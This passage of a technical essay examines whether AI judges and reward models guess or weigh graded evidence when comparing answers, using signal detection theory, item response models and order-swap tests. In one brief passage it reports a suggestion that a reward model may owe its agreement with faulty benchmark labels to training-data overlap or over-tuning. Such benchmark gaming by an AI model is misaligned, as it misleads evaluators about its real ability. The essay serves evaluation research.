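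### The second-choice test

A more direct test requires at least three options. In a version with four, people who choose wrongly choose again from the remaining three. Under know-or-guess, an error means the person had no information, so the second choice should be right one time in three. If evidence is graded, the correct option will often have been a close second. With $d' = 1$, the first choice is right 55% of the time, and a second choice after an error is also right about 55% of the time.

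Experiments on people have given conflicting results. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people had to say which of three intervals contained a touch. Their first choices were right 77.7% of the time. After an error, their second choices were right 67.35% of the time, well above the 50% the threshold model predicts.

Yellott and Curnow (1967), in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, got the opposite result. They flashed a grid of 16 letters for a few thousandths of a second, and four people had to say which of the letters S, T or U it contained. When their first choice was wrong, their second was right 51% to 54% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier experiments had found above-chance second choices when people tried to recognize speech or briefly displayed words. Yellott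 and Curnow point out that someone who recognizes part of a word can use it to make a second choice, whereas their task depended on spotting one letter.

AI judges could vary in the same way from pair to pair. If the better answer depends on a single fact, such as whether 7 divides 91, a judge may either find that fact or have no evidence. Two essays that differ in dozens of small ways are more likely to provide graded evidence.

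The second-choice test can't be run on a pair, because after an error only the correct answer is left. An evaluator would have to show the judge at least three answers, one of them known to be best. Nobody appears to have published such a test on AI judges. The nearest equivalent is the "Second Chance Game" in Ackerman (2025), *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, in which language models answer questions rather than judge answers. Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. On multiple-choice questions they had originally got wrong, nearly all the models did significantly better than chance. When they changed their answer, most models usually switched to the option they had originally ranked second.

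Those results fit graded evidence, but the game is a less strict test than the classical one. The first answer stayed among the four options, so a model that avoided it and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time instead of a quarter. Ackerman also found that small changes in wording made models change their answers, so some initial errors may have been slips on questions the model could answer.

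### What language models show

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the theory to three small models, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B. The models gave 168,000 answers to factual questions across seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Cacioli measured evidence by the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer. On the main set of trivia questions, a correct answer had a higher value than an incorrect one in 62% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model and the temperature. An uninformative measure would give 50%.

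The evidence also varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. Cacioli suggests that models know some correct answers firmly and others only barely. A mix of known answers and lucky guesses would also produce a wide spread, so the spread alone doesn't refute know-or-guess. But the questions were open-ended, and blind guesses at such questions almost never succeed, so partial knowledge better explains the correct answers with low probabilities.

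Temperature changed the answers as well as how readily a model commits itself. Cacioli had expected only the second effect, similar to how higher stakes make people more cautious. When temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the evidence separated correct from incorrect answers better, but the accuracy of the untuned Llama model fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

The models could easily tell correct answers from randomly chosen incorrect ones, but in most conditions they gave their own incorrect answers a higher probability than the correct ones. Cacioli attributes this to fluency, since a model words its own errors the way it naturally writes. A judge that relied on a similar signal could prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one.

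The study is limited as evidence about AI judges because the models answered questions instead of comparing answers, and the automatic scoring missed many correct answers (a human check put the rate at 30.1%). Cacioli also ran 6,000 forced choices with four options, but recorded no second choices.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, and let them declare ties. In one experiment, the researchers wrote answers that met different numbers of requirements, so they knew the size of each quality gap. Llama 3.1 8B chose the better answer 61% of the time when the gap was one requirement, and every time when it was five. Qwen2.5 32B was right 94% of the time at a gap of one. With a stricter prompt, this fell to 50%, because the judge declared ties on pairs it had previously judged correctly.

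That fall is hard to reconcile with the know-or-guess model. Under that model, a judge that is right 94% of the time must know at least 88% of the answers. A stricter prompt should make it give up its guesses and keep the answers it knows, so it would still be right at least 88% of the time. If the evidence instead varies in strength, the stricter prompt may have raised the margin the judge required before naming a winner.

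Usami and colleagues warn that the prompt may also have made the judge worse at telling responses apart, and they tested it on few pairs. Their larger test, on 102 new pairs, is less decisive. Under the stricter prompt, Qwen3.6 35B fell from 87% to 79%, which is above its know-or-guess minimum of 75%. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 82% to 59%, below its minimum of 65%, but sampling luck could explain that shortfall.

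There is clearer evidence that a judge without useful information doesn't guess at random. Usami and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. For 58 of the pairs, it chose the answer in the same position whichever order they were in, although it could have declared a tie. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that older language models' choices were also generally not random, even when their accuracy was close to chance.

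Errors can also lean towards one verdict. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check whether short science answers contained each item on a checklist. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, whereas a fair coin would make both kinds of error at the same rate. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. A judge that knew most items and said yes whenever it was unsure could produce the one-sidedness, but the clustering suggests that particular lines misled Haiku.

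### Scores below chance

In a forced choice, the know-or-guess model doesn't allow an expected accuracy below 50%, because guessing alone gives 50% and knowledge can only raise it. Signal detection theory gives the same minimum unless $d'$ is negative, which would mean that the judge's evidence tends to favor the worse answer. A score below chance therefore rules out pure guessing, unless it is due to sampling error. Something about the pairs must be leading the judge towards the verdict that the evaluator counts as wrong.

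Sampling error can explain the lowest TASTE score, 41% on 92 pairs, but 41% on 1,000 pairs would be more than five standard errors below chance.

Evaluators should also check how the score treats ties. In another experiment by Usami and colleagues, a judge under the strict prompt chose the better answer on only 58 of 154 pairs that tested precise instruction following (37.7%). But ties counted as misses, so the chance level was no longer 50%.

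If a low score survives these checks, the cause may be misinformation, a shortcut that points the wrong way or bad gold labels. Randomly scattered label errors aren't enough. When a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, a judge whose true accuracy is $p$ has a measured accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - 2e)$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Random errors pull its score towards 50%, but can't push it below 50% unless more than half of the labels are wrong. Otherwise, labels can produce a below-chance score only if they are systematically wrong, for example because someone reversed the coding of A and B, or because hurried annotators preferred the more confident answer on the pairs where it was false. A below-chance score looks the same whether the judge or the labels are at fault, so somebody has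 to recheck the labels on the pairs that produced it.

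## Can an item response model measure how much a judge guesses?

Results from many judges on the same pairs reveal more than a single judge's score can. If weak judges get a pair right about half the time and strong judges nearly always do, the weak ones were probably guessing. If the strong judges get it wrong, the label is worth checking. Item response models use these patterns to estimate each judge's ability and each pair's difficulty. One of them, the three-parameter logistic (3PL) model, also has a parameter for lucky guesses. But that parameter describes a pair rather than a judge, and it is hard to estimate precisely from a typical panel's verdicts.

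### Adding a floor for guessing

Psychometricians developed these models for exams, in which candidates answer questions, or "items". Here the judges are the candidates and the labelled pairs are the items. The 2PL, or two-parameter logistic model, gives each judge $j$ an ability $\theta_j$, and each pair $i$ a difficulty $b_i$ and a slope $a_i$. The probability of a correct verdict is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

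This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares a judge's ability with a pair's difficulty instead of comparing the strengths of two answers. A judge whose ability equals the pair's difficulty is right half the time. The slope sets how quickly accuracy rises around that point, so a pair with a steep slope separates judges just below its difficulty from judges just above it.

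For very weak judges the 2PL curve falls towards zero. That makes sense for open questions, but in a forced choice even a coin is right half the time. The 3PL therefore adds a third parameter, the lower asymptote $c_i$, which acts as a floor:

$$P_{ij} = c_i + (1 - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

With $c = 0.5$, a judge whose ability equals the pair's difficulty is right 75% of the time. (A developer can also put a floor like this into a reward model, which is a separate question.)

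The floor changes how much a correct verdict counts. An evaluator estimates a judge's ability by looking for the value that makes its verdicts most probable. A wrong verdict pulls that estimate down equally hard in both models. In the 3PL, a correct verdict pulls it up only a fraction as hard as in the 2PL:

$$f = \frac{(1 - c)\,\sigma}{c + (1 - c)\,\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the probability of a correct verdict if there were no floor.

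| Probability of a correct verdict without the floor | $f$ with two options ($c = 0.5$) | $f$ with four options ($c = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (pair far too hard for the judge) | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 50% (difficulty equals ability) | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 95% (pair easy for the judge) | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Suppose one judge gets an easy pair right and a hard pair wrong, and a second judge does the reverse. If the pairs have the same slope, the 2PL gives the judges equal abilities. The 3PL gives the second judge a lower ability, because its success on the hard pair was probably a lucky guess, while its failure on the easy pair counts in full. The 3PL can distinguish judges with the same number of correct verdicts, which the formula score can't.

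It can't identify the lucky verdicts, though. Under the know-or-guess model, $\sigma$ is the chance that the judge knows the answer and $c$ is the success rate of its guesses. The share of correct verdicts that are lucky is then

$$\frac{c\,(1 - \sigma)}{c + (1 - c)\,\sigma}$$

If a judge's ability equals the pair's difficulty and the guessing parameter $c$ is 0.5, the model gives a correct verdict a one-third probability of being a guess. Because $c$ is a property of the pair, this probability is the same for every judge of that ability, even if one knew the answer and another guessed it.

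### How much information guessing destroys

The precision of an ability estimate depends on the Fisher information in each verdict. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use this quantity to decide which question to give a language model next. For one item it is

$$I(\theta) = \frac{P'(\theta)^2}{P(\theta)\,\big(1 - P(\theta)\big)}$$

where $P'$ is the rate at which accuracy rises with ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

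Without a floor, the information is $a^2\sigma(1 - \sigma)$. A floor multiplies this by the same fraction $f$. When the judge's ability equals the pair's difficulty, $f$ simplifies to $(1 - c)/(1 + c)$, which is one third for two options and 60% for four. With two options, an evaluator would then need three forced choices to learn as much as from one question with the same slope and difficulty that nobody could guess. The loss is much larger for pairs that are too hard for the judge and smaller for easy pairs, but a two-option forced choice never gives more than half the information that such a question would.

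Guessing also changes which pairs are most informative. Without a guessing floor, a pair carries the most information about judges that get it right 50% of the time. With $c = 0.5$, the most informative pairs are those the judge gets right about 81% of the time, and they carry only 36% as much information as the most informative pairs without guessing.

### Why the floor is hard to estimate

These calculations take $c$ as known. Estimating it requires verdicts from judges that are too weak to do anything but guess, and a panel may have very few of them. The other judges' verdicts often fit several combinations of floor, slope and difficulty. For example, here are two curves for the same pair, with abilities scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

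| Judge's ability | Accuracy with $c = 0.5$, slope 2, difficulty 0 | Accuracy with $c = 0$, slope 1.1, difficulty −1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 50% | 11% |
| −1 | 56% | 53% |
| 0 | 75% | 77% |
| 1 | 94% | 91% |

The curves differ by at most about three points for abilities between −1 and 1, where most judges are, so an evaluator would need hundreds of judges at each ability level to tell the curves apart. The difference is obvious at −3, but only about one judge in 740 is that weak if abilities follow a normal distribution.

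In one case even unlimited data isn't enough. If all pairs have the same slope $a$, the 3PL can be written in terms of a judge's strength $s = e^{a\theta}$ and a pair's hardness $h = e^{ab}$:

$$P = \frac{s + c\,h}{s + h}$$

If two judges have strengths 1 and 3, and two pairs have hardness 2 and 4 and a floor of 0.5 each, the judges are right 67% and 80% of the time on the first pair, and 60% and 71% on the second. All four probabilities stay exactly the same if both strengths rise by 1, both hardnesses fall by 1, and the floors change to 0 for the first pair and one third for the second. So no number of verdicts could show whether guesses on the first pair succeed half the time or never.

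The analyst has to assume either a value for the floor of at least one pair or a shape for the distribution of abilities. Li and colleagues, for instance, selected models whose abilities roughly followed a normal curve. To do so, they excluded the very weakest models, whose near-zero scores made the 3PL estimates unstable, but those models might have been the best evidence about the floor.

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) shows how much such assumptions can matter. Choi reanalyzed 1,000 people's answers to five Law School Admission Test questions, each with five options, fitting the data several times with different priors (assumptions made before seeing the data about a parameter's likely values). For the easiest question, a prior centered near one in five gave a floor of 0.32, while a prior that treated all values as equally likely gave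 0.82. A floor of 0.82 would mean that someone who knew nothing had an 82% chance of answering correctly. Because 92.4% of people got this question right, there were few wrong answers from weak candidates, which are needed to estimate the floor. Choi considers the hardest question stable, but even its floor fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

In simulations with a true floor of 0.2, Choi compared estimates of the floor under an informative prior and a flat one. The two estimates differed by 0.214 on average for questions that at least 90% of people got right, and by 0.002 for questions that fewer than 60% got right. Lengthening the test from 4 questions to 40 did not change this difference, because the other questions contain no information about a given question's floor. Raising the number of people from 1,000 to 64,000 cut it from 0.310 to 0.033.

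Most of these figures come from Choi's model, which restricts ability to between 0 and 1. The 3PL's floor was no more stable in a matched comparison, where changing the prior moved it by 0.140 on average, compared with 0.103 for the floor in Choi's model.

The floor is especially hard to estimate for AI judges. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested averaged about 91% on RewardBench, so many of its pairs must be in the range where Choi found the floor least certain. Adding pairs, the usual way to improve a benchmark, doesn't help here, and nobody has 64,000 different judges. An evaluator could add coin-flipping programs to the panel as very weak judges, but this would only build a floor of 0.5 into the data, without showing how weak language models behave.

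### Fixing the floor at one half

The alternative is to set $c$ to the chance level, $1/k$, instead of estimating it. Choi recommends this, or a 2PL model, for questions that more than about 90% of people get right. In one of his simulations, fixing $c$ changed the typical error in people's estimated abilities only from 0.0831 to 0.0825.

But that simulation fixed the floor at its true value. For AI judges, 0.5 may not be the true value for any pair. Suppose the weak judges on a panel always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 65 of 100 pairs. Their accuracy is 100% on those 65 pairs and 0% on the other 35, so a floor of 0.5 would be wrong on every pair. Shuffling the positions of the answers wouldn't help, because the judges would pick the longer answer in either position.

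With enough weak judges, an analyst who estimated $c$ freely would find floors near 1 for some pairs and near 0 for others, averaging 0.65. Those estimates would be accurate, but they wouldn't measure guessing, because none of these judges guesses. For language models, $c$ is better understood as the accuracy of weak judges on a pair, whatever the cause. A value well below 0.5 suggests that something about the worse answer leads them to choose it.

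### Does the 3PL work better for language models?

Li and colleagues compared the 3PL with the 2PL on five benchmarks, using data from thousands of language models. These models were answering questions, not judging answers. The researchers fitted each item response model to the results, then ran an adaptive test that gave each language model the most informative questions until its ability estimate was precise enough. They also used the short test to predict each model's accuracy on the whole benchmark. Under the strictest stopping rule, the results were:

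| Benchmark | Questions asked, 3PL | Questions asked, 2PL | Error in predicted accuracy, 3PL | Error in predicted accuracy, 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 198 | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 61 | 2.3 points | 4.9 points |
| GSM8K | 70 | 100 | 3.9 points | 3.6 points |
| ARC | 89 | 135 | 3.2 points | 6.8 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 81 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |

The 3PL was clearly better on TruthfulQA, where it also gave more accurate ability estimates. On the other four benchmarks, the 2PL's ability estimates were slightly closer to those from the full set of questions, but the 2PL needed more questions to produce them. Li and colleagues conclude that the 3PL is a flexible choice rather than a requirement.

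The 3PL did worst compared with the 2PL on WinoGrande, where every question has two options. It should have helped most there if the floor mainly captured guessing. The 2PL used almost three times as many questions on WinoGrande, which accounts for some of its advantage. But under the loosest stopping rule, where the counts were closer (51 for the 2PL and 32 for the 3PL), the 2PL's error was still lower, at 3.6 points compared with 5.0.

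The 3PL needed fewer questions even though guessing reduces information, probably because its slopes were steeper. In the example with two curves for the same pair, the curve with a floor has a slope of 2 and the one without has a slope of 1.1. For a judge of average ability, the information is 0.33 with the floor and 0.21 without it, although the two curves predict almost the same accuracy. A floor set too high can therefore make a test look more precise than it is, in which case an adaptive test would stop too early.

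Li and colleagues also warn against interpreting $c$ as guessing. They suggest that a language model's floor may instead reflect a preference for certain answers, the conventions of the prompt, the way the model generates text, memorized questions or learned rules of thumb. GSM8K, for example, consists of mathematical word problems with no answer options, so a blind guess would almost never be right. A floor well above zero on such a question would need another explanation.

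Item response models can still use more information than the number of correct answers. Two language models each got 83.3% of WinoGrande right, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the harder questions. Li and colleagues explain that correct answers to hard questions are strong evidence of ability, but this isn't always true in the 3PL. If all the questions had equal slopes, the 3PL would give a higher estimate to the model that did better on the easy ones, as in the example of the two judges. The first model got the higher estimate here because the harder questions also had steeper slopes.

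The ability estimates also gave more consistent rankings than accuracy did. Between random halves of WinoGrande, rankings by accuracy had a correlation of 0.943, while rankings by ability had a correlation of 0.981. This was the largest improvement among the five benchmarks, as one would expect if lucky guesses add the most noise when there are only two options.

### Item response models of AI judges

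Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, fitted a 2PL to panels of 38 to 174 judges on four pairwise benchmarks. Li then divided the variation in the results into a part due to differences between judges and a part due to differences between pairs:

| Benchmark | Judges | Pairs | Share of variance due to judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 350 | 84.3% |
| RewardBench | 104 | 2,985 | 99.8% |
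| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 1,865 | 96.4% |
| LLMBar | 53 | 419 | 94.2% |

Li concludes that the choice of judges contributes far more uncertainty than the choice of pairs. The RewardBench figure implies that the judges' abilities are spread about 22 times as widely as the pairs' difficulties, which seems doubtful because RewardBench includes a section of deliberately tricky pairs.

The way Li wrote the model could produce such a figure. The slope belongs to the judge instead of the pair:

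$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha_j(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

If a judge is right about 90% of the time on easy and hard pairs alike, its slope must be close to zero. With a slope of 0.1, its ability must be about 22 points above the difficulty of the pairs. A few such judges could dominate the variance.

Giving each judge a slope lets the model describe a judge that always flips a coin without needing a floor, because a judge with a slope of exactly zero is right half the time on every pair. But the model can't describe a judge that recognizes the better answer in easy pairs and flips a coin on hard ones. For any judge with a positive slope, the predicted accuracy falls towards zero as pairs get harder, instead of levelling off at 50%.

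On JudgeBench, the estimated abilities correlated at 0.995 with plain accuracy. When every judge evaluates the same pairs, fitting this 2PL model barely changes which judges rank highest.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a different member of the family, the graded response model. Their judges rate single answers, for example from 1 to 5, and the model estimates the probability that a rating is at least $k$:

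$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the answer, not the ability of the judge. Each version of the judge's prompt, such as one with typos or synonyms, has its own slope $\alpha_p$ and thresholds $\beta_{pk}$. The model has no guessing term. If a judge gave ratings at random, the slopes would be close to zero and the estimates of quality would be very uncertain. The researchers measure that uncertainty with a reliability score and treat values above 0.7 as acceptable. A low score could mean that the judge rates at random, but it could also mean that the judge uses the scale inconsistently.

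### A 3PL for pairwise judges

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit 3PL curves to pairwise judges to find faulty gold labels, not to measure guessing. They ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some, including JudgeBench and RM-Bench, were pairwise, and others had four options.

They first estimated the models' abilities with the floor fixed at one half or one quarter, according to the number of options. This first fit used only items on which the stronger models tended to do better. They then kept the abilities fixed and fitted each item separately with a 4PL, which adds a ceiling $d_i$:

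$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

The strongest models nearly always match the gold label on a sound item, so the ceiling should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, the strongest models should nearly always disagree with it. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. The first fit is a 3PL with a freely estimated floor. In the second, agreement with the label starts at $c$ for weak models and falls to zero for strong ones. If the second curve fits better, the item is suspect.

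The method flagged 874 items, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 considered 81% of them mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it judged 95% to be mislabelled. GPT-5.4 made these judgments after reading other models' arguments for and against each label, so this isn't the same as a check by people. In one flagged item, the gold label favored an answer about Japanese business etiquette that tells readers women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

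This partly solves the problem of telling a misinformed judge from a wrong label. With 114 models, a label that the weak ones accept and the strong ones reject is probably wrong. But the method fails when the strong models share a misconception. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked carefully. On those six, the weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while the stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel stress that you can't tell a shared misconception from a bad label by the results alone.

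They also tested keeping the floor at chance in the item-by-item fits. Of the changes they tried to the fitting limits, this one harmed the detection of faulty labels most, probably because weak models don't agree with a faulty label exactly half the time. If the longer answer was wrongly labeled as better, for instance, weak models that prefer long answers may agree with the label almost always, and a curve that has to start at 50% can't fit that pattern. The prompt also let the generative judges declare a tie, so a judge picking at random among all the verdicts would match the label less than half the time.

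One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the suspicious labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. They couldn't check because the training data isn't public. A judge trained on the labels can be right on pairs that would otherwise be too hard for it, and in a 3PL those successes look like lucky guesses.

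### One ability or several

All of these models except the graded response model place judges on a single scale of ability. If judging requires several skills, some apparent guessing may be specialization. Suppose a judge is excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else. Its overall ability will be low, so its correct verdicts on hard mathematical pairs will look like lucky guesses. If the panel contains several such judges, the estimated floor for those pairs will rise above one half, even though the judges know the answers.

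Land and Bikel found specialization of this kind when they let each model's ability vary between benchmarks. Reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on factual multiple-choice questions. The differences were modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across models, and a single ability per model still predicted individual results fairly well. When Land and Bikel hid 10% of the results and predicted them from the rest, the average log-loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happened) was 0.271, compared with 0.339 when predicting from each item's average accuracy alone.

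A single ability can also predict results well without measuring judgment. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general capabilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often a stand-in for model size. Large judges may score higher for many reasons, including knowing more facts. Judges trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel removed models whose results were too similar, but they note that their panel still amounts to fewer than 114 independent judges. If the weakest judges all learned the same shortcut, their agreement on a pair would look like stronger evidence about that pair's floor than it is.

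## Do swapped orders and repeated trials expose guesses?

An evaluator can show a judge the same pair twice, reversing the order of the two answers the second time. A judge that recognizes the better answer should pick it both times, while a judge that guesses at random will contradict itself on about half of the pairs. The swap gives the evaluator more information than accuracy alone because each pair has three possible results: right twice, wrong twice, or split, meaning that the judge picked a different answer each time.

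### Knowledge, misinformation and guesses

Let $k$ be the share of pairs on which the judge knows the better answer, $m$ the share on which it is misinformed, and $g$ the share on which it guesses. If the judge tosses a fresh coin for every guess, a guessed pair comes out right twice a quarter of the time, wrong twice a quarter of the time and split half of the time:

$$\text{right twice} = k + \tfrac{g}{4}, \qquad \text{wrong twice} = m + \tfrac{g}{4}, \qquad \text{split} = \tfrac{g}{2}$$

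Suppose a judge sees each of 100 pairs twice and is right both times on 62, wrong both times on 18 and split on 20. Two random guesses disagree half the time, so the 20 splits imply 40 guessed pairs, of which 10 were right both times by luck and 10 were wrong both times. That leaves 52 pairs the judge got right without guessing and 8 it got wrong without guessing.

Now suppose that the judge picks the first answer whenever it is unsure. Every guessed pair then splits, because the better answer comes first in only one of the two orders. The same results now mean something different:

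| How the judge guesses | Known ($k$) | Misinformed ($m$) | Guessed ($g$) | $k - m$ | Accuracy over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin each time | 52 | 8 | 40 | 44 | 72% |
| Always the first answer | 62 | 18 | 20 | 44 | 72% |

The formula score is 44 in both rows because it only measures knowledge minus misinformation. To separate knowledge from misinformation, the evaluator has to know how the judge guesses.

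A third kind of guess produces no splits. An unsure judge might always pick the longer answer, on pairs where length has nothing to do with quality. It would then choose the same answer in both orders, and would be wrong in both as often as right in both. All 18 wrong-twice pairs could be such guesses, along with 18 of the right-twice pairs, and the judge would then have known only 44 pairs. So these results fit any $k$ from 44 to 62. Accuracy alone would allow any $k$ from 44 to 72. The swap lowers the upper limit by half the number of splits and leaves the lower limit, which is the formula score, unchanged.

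A judge could also produce 62, 18 and 20 without guessing. Under signal detection theory, this would happen if the judge had a $d'$ of 0.86, a mild preference for the first position, and the same evidence about each pair in both orders. Swapping the order would change its verdict only on the pairs where its evidence was weakest, and even there its evidence would favor the better answer about 55% of the time.

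### Which answer does an unsure judge pick?

The direction of the splits can rule out fresh coin tosses. A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the first answer in both orders as often as the second, but many judges have position bias, a tendency to favor one position regardless of the answers' content. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured this bias on pairs of summaries. Among the pairs on which order affected Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge chose the second answer in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also favored the second answer, 273 to 27, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was closer to even, at 68 to 38. For the first two judges, the calculation for a judge that always picks the same position is a better approximation than the one for coin tosses.

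An evaluator can't assume that such a habit on one task will hold on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini instead favored the first answer, which won most of the trials on 21 of 29 questions.

The split rate can also rule out fresh coin tosses. If every guess were a coin toss, a judge would be wrong twice at least half as often as it split, because $m$ can't be negative. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) swapped the answers in 534 JudgeBench pairs for four small judges, which split on 31.5% to 50.4% of them. Qwen3 1.7B split the most, so it should have been wrong twice on at least 25.2% of the pairs. But each of the four judges was right on at least 60% of the pairs it didn't split, so Qwen3 1.7B was wrong twice on at most 19.8% of all pairs.

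Each split pair has one right verdict and one wrong one, so accuracy over both orders is 50% whatever caused the split. The four judges' original verdicts on these pairs were right 47% to 51% of the time, which doesn't show that the judges were guessing.

Shaik and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on each judge's internal activations, recorded just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would split when the order was swapped and one that wouldn't, the predictor assigned the splitting pair the higher risk 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It did better than a predictor based on the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of its verdicts, its choice and the lengths of the answers. The activations therefore contain information about how much the order will matter before the answers are swapped.

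In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take inconsistency as a sign that a judge is guessing at random. On their benchmark of 1,483 reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right in both orders on 24.3% of the pairs, wrong in both on 24.6%, and right in only one on 51.1%. Random guessing would average 25%, 25% and 50%. But a judge could produce the same figures without guessing, by always picking the first answer on half of the pairs and following an irrelevant feature on the other half.

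The split rate also depends on how the evaluator reads the verdict. Some evaluators save time by comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the judge's first word, without letting it write anything. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that, on 924 pairs where the judge would not have opened with a verdict, this shortcut produced splits on 89.7%, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its full response. Doubling 89.7% to estimate the share of guesses would give an impossible 179%. Accuracy moved by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

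### Consistent but wrong

Repeating a question in the same order is a much weaker test than swapping the order. At a temperature of zero, a judge always chooses its most probable next word, so it should repeat even its guesses. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the original order, none of the four judges changed any verdicts. When they swapped the answers, each judge changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

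Norman and colleagues found the same combination in two widely used judges, Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated runs, but they also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B favored one position in 69% of its verdicts over both orders. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, so the imbalance must come from splits, where the same position wins twice. Leaving ties aside, Qwen must have split on at least 38% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored neither position overall, but it may still have split on some pairs, because splits towards the first answer could have cancelled splits towards the second.

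Higher temperatures make repeats more informative. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% at 1. A developer can also use the repeats as votes, though voting can't correct a habit that all the judgments share. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that was right on 59.2% of pairs with checkable answers. Taking the majority verdict from 32 judgments per pair raised its accuracy to 61.9%. Since voting can't help under know-or-guess, this judge must have had weak evidence on some pairs.

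Zhu explains why reliability statistics are easy to misread as measures of accuracy. In a pilot, a judge marked 20 answers twice and gave identical scores, for a reliability of 1.000. It would have got the same figure with inaccurate marks, as long as it repeated them. Zhu then tested KR-20, a statistic that needs no repeats because it measures how strongly the items on a checklist rise and fall together across answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, which made errors on 4.7% of the items, had a KR-20 of 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for the error-free gold labels. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 when Zhu made the answers differ more in quality, so the statistic mostly reflects the answers being marked.

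Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions while keeping the answers and checklist fixed. Swapping the order follows the same principle, since it also changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict. But a few variations don't give a precise estimate of reliability. When Zhu simulated studies using three wordings of the instructions and a judge that always gave the same verdict for a given wording, most reliability estimates fell between 0.67 and 0.99.

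A judge can pass these tests by relying on a shortcut such as formatting, which moves with the answer when the evaluator swaps positions. In the 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges preferred answers formatted with headings, lists and bold type in 73% to 97% of pairs, while human annotators preferred them in 57%. These judges would often agree with themselves and with one another for a reason that most of the humans didn't share.

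Discarding inconsistent verdicts can also reduce accuracy. In the same paper, an order-swap procedure threw out correct verdicts, which lowered every judge's accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs.

### Identical answers

If the judge may declare a tie, an evaluator can show it two copies of the same answer. Any preference must then come from something other than the answers' quality. Usami and colleagues call such a preference "dark current", after the current a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

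They included copies in their 102-pair comparison of a neutral and a strict prompt, mentioned earlier. The questions came from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of its six categories. For each question, the judge compared a good answer with an exact copy of it and, separately, with a worse answer of similar length. A judge passed the clone test if the 95% upper bound on its rate of preferring one copy over the other was below 5%. It passed the utility test if the 95% lower bound on its rate of choosing the better answer was at least 75%, with ties counted as misses.

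| Judge | Prompt | Preferences between 102 pairs of copies | Better answer chosen | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
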